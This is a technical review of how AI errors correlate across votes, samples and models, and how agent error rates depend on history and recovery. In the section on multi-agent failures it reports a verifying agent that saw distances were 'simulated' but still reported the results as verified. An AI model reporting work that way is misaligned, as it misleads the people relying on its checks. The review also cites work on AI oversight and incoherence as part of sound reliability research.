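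LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) begins each step with ordinary one-move samples, normally as many as there are checkers on a side. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. Otherwise it has the model write out the next eight moves and boards, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any of these forecasts that contradict the moves already made. Each remaining forecast's prediction for the current step counts as one vote, and LEAD collects forecasts until one answer leads by three votes.

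Pushkin and Abbe added the forecasts because a wrong board may lead to contradictions a few moves later, which would let the model notice and correct the mistake before it commits to a move. But their results suggest that where the forecast starts matters more. GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers a side was hard mainly when it was the first step the model had to work out from a given board. Forecasts that started at that step got it right 50% of the time, those that started one step earlier got it right 74% of the time, and those that started two or three steps earlier always got it right.

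They also removed parts of the method one at a time. For o4-mini with 13 checkers a side, the full method succeeded in 76% of attempts. It succeeded in 28% when forecasts stopped at the current step, and in none when eight-move forecasts were made only from the current position. Votes from different starting positions come from different prompts, so they are less likely to repeat the same misreading than repeated samples from one prompt.

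LEAD looks ahead only when the first samples disagree, but on a very hard step they may all give the same wrong answer. If 95% of samples contain the same wrong board, for example, 17 samples will all contain it 42% of the time. Pushkin and Abbe encountered this problem with GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side and with Qwen3 at 16, where the normal settings would have given a success rate near zero. They raised the number of initial samples to 70, which in the example would cut the chance of a unanimous mistake to 3%. LEAD also uses more tokens than voting, and it did worse than voting for Qwen3 at 14 checkers a side.

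All four models date from 2025, and these boards may be easy for newer ones. But Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and found that difficulty was still uneven.

### How much of the error varies between attempts

If most errors were sampling noise, hard steps would be a minor problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for the view that most errors are noise. It examines whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. That is an AI safety question, but the paper's measurements are also relevant to voting.

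They sampled each question at least 30 times and divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer to a given question, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

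The measure is simplest for a question with two possible answers. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and each answer is scored by its squared distance from the correct one (the Brier score). Up to a common factor, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance share is p. In the earlier example, the model was right 40% of the time, so 40% of the error counts as variance, even though voting makes a wrong answer more likely.

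Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version based on logarithms of probabilities, and found similar patterns with the Brier score. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, safety questionnaires and SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for agents to fix. In every case, the variance share was higher on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning also had a higher variance share, but were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced the variance share for most of them, but this effect was much weaker.

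The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy questions and a somewhat higher one on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

Taken at face value, the link with reasoning length suggests that voting should help on long tasks, since variance is the part of the error that more samples can reduce. Hägele and colleagues showed this reduction with o4-mini on GPQA. They drew 320 answers to each question, in which the model gave a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, so about 3% of it remained at E = 32. The bias stayed the same. They warn that the method is often impractical for agents, because an agent can't usually undo an action and try it again. Voting before the action avoids this problem, but only for steps that the model can work out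 without acting.

### What the variance share leaves out

Question difficulty may explain much of the pattern. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly every time and the other five wrongly every time. None of its error on these questions is variance. Suppose it then answers 100 harder questions with two options each, and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Variance now makes up 70% of its error, even though reasoning length had no effect.

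Comparing long and short answers to the same question removes this problem but leaves another. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer one can be made to support several. If so, the longer answers vary more because of the question, and their greater spread is weak evidence about whether models become erratic as they reason. Whatever its cause, the correlation would still be useful for voting as long as the most common answer was right.

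The variance share does not show whether the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and the model chooses the correct one 35% of the time, one wrong one 30% of the time and each of the others 17.5% of the time. By the Brier score, 56% of the error is variance, and voting will find the right answer with enough votes. If the model instead chooses the correct option 30% of the time and that wrong one 35% of the time, the variance share is still 52%, but voting will find the wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues also computed a version of bias that distinguishes these cases, because it is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. They did not report a variance share for this version, because its bias and variance do not simply add up across questions.

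Averaging over questions can also hide a hard step. In a task with 100 yes-or-no steps, the model might be right 95% of the time on 99 of them and 5% of the time on the last. About 80% of the total error is then variance. Voting removes almost all of that variance, but the task still fails nearly every time because of the last step. A high variance share is therefore compatible with this kind of failure, which occurs in Checkers Jumping.

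Voting with a fixed prompt may also fail to remove some of the measured variance. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues prompted the model with each of ten random sets of worked examples and drew three samples per set, so the variance they measured includes the effect of changing the examples. Votes that all use the same prompt would share that effect, which would then count as bias. Varying the examples between votes might remove it, much as LEAD gains from varying the starting position.

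RobertM, in the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a model that is almost never wrong can count as highly incoherent if its rare errors vary, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also considers the evidence on model size mixed at best, but accepts that the paper could honestly have reported a link between incoherence and task length. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. Voting depends on how consistent errors are across samples,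 so the objection to the name matters less here than the problem of averaging.

A direct comparison of models with and without reasoning suggests the opposite. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks from models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. This need not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer with shorter reasoning and whose measure also depends on how often the model is right. But better reasoning can leave errors that are harder to outvote. The overall effect was smaller than expected, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which choosing a different sample could change the result.

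### Whether a system can tell that a step is hard

A system that could recognise hard steps could stop voting on them and try something else. LEAD uses disagreement between samples as a warning sign, but this is unreliable because its samples sometimes agree on a wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested this signal on GPQA Diamond. Choosing the best number of votes for each question with hindsight would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single answer, though cross-validation reduced this figure. Rules that chose the number from the agreement between samples, or from the model's uncertainty about its next token, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 votes.

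Giving more weight to answers the model was confident in did not help much either. Althoubi compared plain majority voting with confidence-weighted methods in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found no weighted method that was reliably better. In some cases, a higher probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on.

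Another option is to let further reasoning or a second model overrule the vote. This can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared several such methods for three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Overruling a weaker model with another model's answer could improve the weaker model's results, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

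## Errors shared across samples and across models

A model's error rate varies from step to step, and hard steps are the extreme case. This variation is enough to make replicas fail on the same steps, even if each one answers without seeing the others.

### Independent samples that fail together

Samples from the same prompt are independent, so if we knew that the model gets a prompt wrong 30% of the time, one wrong answer would not change our estimate for the next. But we rarely know the rate for a particular prompt, so a wrong answer is evidence that the prompt is difficult. This makes a second wrong answer more likely than the average error rate across prompts suggests.

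*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate when models make rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.91 between two samples from the same model and 0.59 between two different models. Subtracting the average error on each question reduced the correlation to between −0.01 and 0.03.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the size of the effect in 1985, for separately written computer programs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out their model. Let θ be the probability that a replica errs on a given step. Two replicas both err there with probability θ², and averaging this over all steps gives

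P(both wrong) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independent errors at a uniform rate would produce. The table shows how much the variance can add when the average error rate is 0.2%.

| How the errors are distributed | Two replicas both wrong | Three replicas all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all steps | 4 in a million | 8 in a billion |
| One step in 50 fails 10% of the time | 200 in a million | 20 in a million |
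| One step in 500 always fails | 2,000 in a million | 2,000 in a million |

MAKER's average error rate was almost the same, at 0.22%, but its double errors suggest that it did not belong in the first row.

For two different models, the product of their average error rates replaces the squared mean, and the covariance between their error rates replaces the variance. The covariance is positive when the same steps tend to be difficult for both models. It can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose one method errs on 0.4% of the steps in the first half of a task and never in the second half, while another does the reverse. If the halves have equal numbers of steps, each method has an average error rate of 0.2%, but they never fail on the same step.

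### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Eckhardt and Lee were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

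Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form an obtuse triangle. The error appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages.

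Voting nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two good programs could outvote. The shared mistake was harder to remove. The figures are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, in which case any group of three that included at least two of them would fail on those inputs too.

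A vote among all 48 programs would have removed even these errors and been right every time, because 27 of the programs never failed. When only a minority of programs share a mistake, extra replicas can help despite the correlation.

### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Wrong votes do less harm when they are spread over different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: Stanford's HELM, with 71 models on 14,042 questions, and a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models on 12,032 questions.

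When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even when their developers and architectures differed.

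Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows the HELM data question by question, including one on election law that none of the 71 models answered correctly. A more accurate model makes fewer real mistakes, so faulty keys would account for a larger share of its apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend.

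Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that allows for chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if they were independent. For two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options, it is about 81%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

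Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

The pattern may not extend to programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. The tests that stronger models' programs failed overlapped less with those that other models' programs failed. But programs from the same model tended to fail together, however strong the model was.

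Question format also affects how many errors models appear to share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Every model failed the same ten questions (13%) without options, but with options each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer, because in a large group at least one model is likely to guess the right option. They can also exaggerate agreement between wrong answers, because there are few to choose from.

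### How many votes a panel is worth

The average of n independent votes has 1/n of the variance of a single vote. If each pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. In this sense, the n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this effective number of votes approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand votes are worth less than two independent ones.

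Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

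More models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

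Kohli also tested whether the models failed on items that people found difficult, as measured by annotator disagreement. Difficulty for people explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were reporting a contradiction where most people saw none. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a step's difficulty depends on who attempts it, and these models seem to share difficulties that people don't have.

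The effective number of votes does not determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective votes. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, with the four possible combinations equally likely, the majority is wrong 75% of the time. If instead either exactly one or all three are wrong, again with four equally likely combinations, the majority is wrong 25% of the time.

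Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole group of three or more is wrong together. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise comparison, but an underestimate like this would make a large panel look more reliable than it is.

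### Repeated attempts at agent tasks

Several studies from 2026 measured shared failures on agent tasks instead of exam questions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to keep building on their own code, and counted a task as solved only if every step passed. Each model made four attempts at each of 69 tasks. The last column below gives the results expected if attempts were independent and every task were equally difficult.

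| Model | Average success per attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts | Expected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |

The Claude models' failures therefore recurred on the same tasks much more than Gemini's did. No model solved 38 of the tasks.

Failures also coincided across models on SWE-bench Verified. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined single attempts by seven recent models and found 994 failures. Of these, 448 were on the 64 issues that all seven models failed. If the models had failed independently at their average rate, there would probably have been no such issues.

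Shi and Assunção used repeated runs of two older Llama models on 522 issues to separate persistent difficulty from chance. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited than the other to a particular issue. This suggests that a second attempt can often help, but that using a different model for it adds little. However, Llama models of two sizes may resemble each other more than models from different companies do.

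Repeated failures were even more common in *Unsatz* (2026), which tested agents on scientific discovery problems. Two agents each attempted 80 problems three times. When the first attempt at a problem succeeded, 49 of the 70 later attempts also succeeded. When the first failed, only 16 of the 250 later attempts succeeded. The correlation between attempts was 0.66 for one agent and 0.69 for the other. Two stronger agents, tested on fewer problems, had correlations of 0.45 and 0.55.

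The correlation between repeated attempts also varies with the type of task. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 of 100 database tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three, and had mixed results on the other seven. In contrast, *EVA-Bench* (2026) found correlations of 0.27 to 0.31 between a voice agent's attempts at the same task. Nine attempts are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.67, and to about 2.7 at 0.29.

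These correlations are for whole tasks, and they can make voting on individual steps look less useful than it is. An agent that takes 100 steps, with an independent 5% chance of error on each, finishes without an error only 0.6% of the time, so nearly all repeated runs would fail, as they would if the task were impossible. Resampling each step until one answer leads by three votes would raise the success rate to 98.6%. Whole-task results therefore can't distinguish a task with one hard step from a task with many slightly unreliable ones. Telling them apart requires resampling individual steps.

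### What greater variety can and cannot remove

Samples from the same prompt are already independent, so raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but not more independent. At a temperature of zero, replicas are nearly identical and voting is almost pointless, so some randomness is necessary. Patel and colleagues recommend using different temperatures for different replicas to reduce the correlation between errors.

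A lower correlation can be misleading, however. Suppose one step in 500 always fails and the rest never do, so the correlation between two replicas' errors is 1. Now suppose a higher temperature reduces the error rate on the hard step to 90% but raises it to 1% on every other step. The correlation falls to 0.14, but the replicas still fail together on 1.7 steps in a thousand, down from 2.0, and voting still gives the wrong answer on the hard step. A higher temperature can help when a model keeps giving a wrong answer that is only slightly more likely than the right one, but it is unlikely to correct a firm misunderstanding.

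Kohli's panel had about the same number of effective votes at two temperatures. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), separate runs of an agent typically called the same tools in the same order and differed only in the values they supplied. Resampling such an agent could correct a mistaken value but would probably repeat a mistaken plan.

Paraphrasing the prompt can remove errors that come from a particular wording or layout, such as MAKER's errors about which end of a list was the top, but not errors that come from the model's knowledge or from the problem itself. The available evidence is mostly about changes to the instructions. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution. A vote of three programs achieved 41% of the gain expected if failures were independent when all three programs came from the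 same kind of request, and 44% when the requests differed.

This is weak evidence against paraphrasing, because the description of the problem stayed the same. LEAD's success with different starting positions suggests that rewording the problem may help more than changing the instructions for solving it.

Using different models removes errors specific to one model. In the same experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, three programs from one model achieved 27% of the gain expected if errors were independent, and programs from different models achieved 44%. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for effective votes, three samples from one model count as 1.15 independent votes, and three from different models count as 1.63. The mixed group's answers were also 2.7 percentage points more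 accurate on average.

Mixing models can also lower accuracy if it brings in weaker ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. It is also hard to find models whose errors differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

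Models from different companies likely share errors partly because they are trained on much of the same public text. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that mixing models removed some shared errors but not those caused by the difficulty of the task itself. Four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate's behaviour in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, even though the models in the mixed group were individually less accurate.

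Using a method other than a language model can remove errors that all language models share, and it is the most plausible way to get the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described. In Checkers Jumping, for example, a model could choose the move and a short program could update the board. The program would not lose a checker in a long row. Ghanem makes the same point about software security, where mathematical proofs and programs that analyse code by fixed rules need not miss the same errors as a model, at least among the kinds of error they cover.

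A model asked for a different method may not produce one. Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions, but this had little effect on which tests the programs failed. Changing the programming language helped a little, raising the achieved share of the expected gain from 37% to 44%. Ron and colleagues' agents, however, made the same geometric mistake in three languages because they had translated the same wrong idea into each.

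Even replicas that use different methods usually work from the same task description. The missile specification left unclear which of two methods a program should use to measure an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but Ron and colleagues found that they could give different answers in borderline cases once the program allowed for rounding.

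## Error rates that depend on what has already gone wrong

Replicas of a step usually share more than the task description. They also share the record of what the agent has done so far, including its mistakes. A gate keeps no such record, and in von Neumann's simplest model it misfires with probability e whatever happened before. For an agent, the corresponding quantity is the conditional error rate, the probability that a step is wrong given the history h that led up to it:

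e(h) = P(step is wrong | h)

This rate counts only new errors. If an agent correctly adds 5 to a subtotal that was already wrong, the new total is wrong, but the step doesn't count as an error. The rate may rise after an earlier error, or late in a task even if there were no earlier errors.

### Ord's half-life model

The simplest model of an agent on a long task ignores history altogether. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute. The minutes are those a human would need for the task, not the agent's own running time. Success then declines with task length in the same way as radioactive decay, and each agent has a half-life T, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time:

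S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is the formula p^n again, with human minutes in place of steps.

Ord compared the model with results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks about 0.32 times as long as the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it should have reached 80% at about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

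He changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new fit to METR's data used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

In a Weibull model, the hazard is constant if the shape parameter k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is smaller. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Let T be the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. With k = 0.6, the agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as T, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But it succeeds on only 84% of tasks a tenth as long as T, compared with 93% under a constant hazard.

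A curve like this can arise even if the hazard does not fall within any single task. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. The agent succeeds on 74% of ten-minute tasks. Extrapolating with a constant hazard gives 17% for one-hour tasks, but the true figure is 47%, because the agent still solves most of the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that every Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from a mix of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks on which the hazard rises.

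Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, since both involve two hours of the same hazard. If the hazard rises, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed. In METR's older data, Ruiqi Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, the same evidence appeared for three of the five strong models with enough suitable runs, but for none of ten models in an analysis limited to tasks that humans had been timed on. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model.

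Even this comparison assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Ruiqi Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of calculations, in which the model multiplies the current value by one listed number and adds another. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so a step can become less reliable before anything has gone wrong.

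### Wrong answers in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether earlier errors themselves cause later ones, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Like a gate's misfire rate, this measure therefore excludes inherited errors.

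Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing context or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline.

Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Every history had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between them. With entirely correct histories, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, which is an effect of length, while very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. But all of these models became less accurate as the share of wrong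 answers increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another mistake when the text is already full of them.

Voting on each turn helped Gemma3 12B only marginally. One possible reason is that all the votes on a turn followed the same history.

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the software also removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Sinha and colleagues read the new reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers.

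Later work shows that some kinds of earlier error do affect reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check these solutions before trying again. On 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one failed solution reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, though on some other problem sets neither lost any accuracy. Telling the open models explicitly that the failed solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared by structure, their new attempts still resembled the failed one.

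These findings are compatible, because a failed attempt at the same problem contains reasoning that the model can reuse, while a wrong total from turn 40 contains little to copy. Agents that retry a failed action are in the situation that Cheng and colleagues tested. Earlier errors also disturb some models more than others. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's accuracy on a problem without earlier errors and its accuracy after two wrong turns, and found 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

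### A two-state model of real agent runs

Errors in real agent tasks cluster strongly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Its annotations, released as a benchmark called TRAVERSE, mark every step of the software engineering and computer use runs as correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and leads away from any path to a solution.

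The first three rows of the table are their measurements, and the last three come from a simple model. The model has two states, "last step correct" and "last step wrong", and the chance of an error depends only on the current state. For software engineering, the long-run share of wrong steps, π, therefore satisfies π = 0.030 × (1 − π) + 0.404 × π, which gives 4.8%.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
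|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Chance of a run with no errors | 43% | 17% |
| The same chance if errors were independent | 25% | 2% |

A 28-step run has a 43% chance (0.97^28) of containing no errors. If errors were independent but just as common overall, the chance would be 25% (0.952^28). Clustering makes error-free runs more likely because it concentrates the same number of errors in fewer runs, but an agent that has made one error is then likely to make more. In the model, a series of consecutive errors lasts an average of 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, compared with 1.05 and 1.13 if errors were independent.

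The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% probably overstates how much one error causes the next, because the figures pool easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in 92 out of every 100 tasks and on 50% of steps in the other eight, and that errors within a task are independent. Across all steps, the error rate is then 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, almost exactly the measured figures. In this example, a wrong step is only a sign that the task is probably one of the hard ones. The example also gives 69% of 28-step runs with no errors, compared with 43% if the measured rates applied equally to every task.

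Some of the dependence is probably real, given what Sinha and colleagues found when they planted errors. Rahman and colleagues also had two language models classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share classified as new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, although the two models agreed only moderately. In multi-turn conversations, *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced more than 70% of errors to the model's earlier responses, including some that were correct but misleading.

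### How often agents recover

The two-state model overstates recovery by treating any correct step as a recovery. An agent that has deleted the wrong file may take correct steps from then on and still fail. In 84% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined in software engineering and computer use, the last step was correct when judged on its own.

They therefore count a recovery only if the agent solves the task after its first mistake. Agents recovered in 30.5% of runs overall, but in 72% of software engineering runs and 19% of computer-use runs. The difference seems to come from feedback. Software agents did not catch 76% of their first mistakes by reasoning alone, but failing tests and error messages exposed many of these. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less information about how to fix it.

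*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Of 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks, agents resolved 725 without help, typically within two or three steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 46% of its errors on desktop tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 66%. An error counts as resolved here even if the agent later fails the task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they resolved every error, but only 18% when they resolved some and 21% when they resolved none.

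Small models recover less often. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had another model judge runs of Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks and found that Qwen3-8B later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps. They then trained models on runs that resumed after a hint about what had gone wrong, which improved average results on both benchmarks. Training can therefore raise the rate of recovery.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied why errors persisted in 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. The original fault typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger of their two collections. In 72% of the failures, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated"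 but still reported the results as verified.

A language model, Claude, did all of this annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often it agreed with human annotators on the same questions. They compared it with human labels only on a related question, which step had been decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The sample also leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and went on to succeed, because it contains only failures. The overall rate at which agents ignore such evidence is therefore probably lower than 88%.

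### When dependence breaks the theorem's condition

Threshold theorems require the error rate to stay below a tolerable limit after every possible history. In the two-state model of software engineering, that limit has to be above the 40.4% error rate that follows an error, even though the average rate is 4.8%.

The weaker condition on groups of errors, that any r given steps all go wrong with probability at most q^r, does not help much. In the model, r steps in a row are all wrong with probability 0.048 × 0.404^(r−1). To meet the condition, q must be at least 0.14 for two steps and 0.33 for ten, and the minimum approaches 0.404 for very long runs. The bound survives this kind of clustering, whereas a cause shared by all replicas can destroy it. But a design must then tolerate an error rate of 0.404 instead of 0.048, which is about eight times as high.

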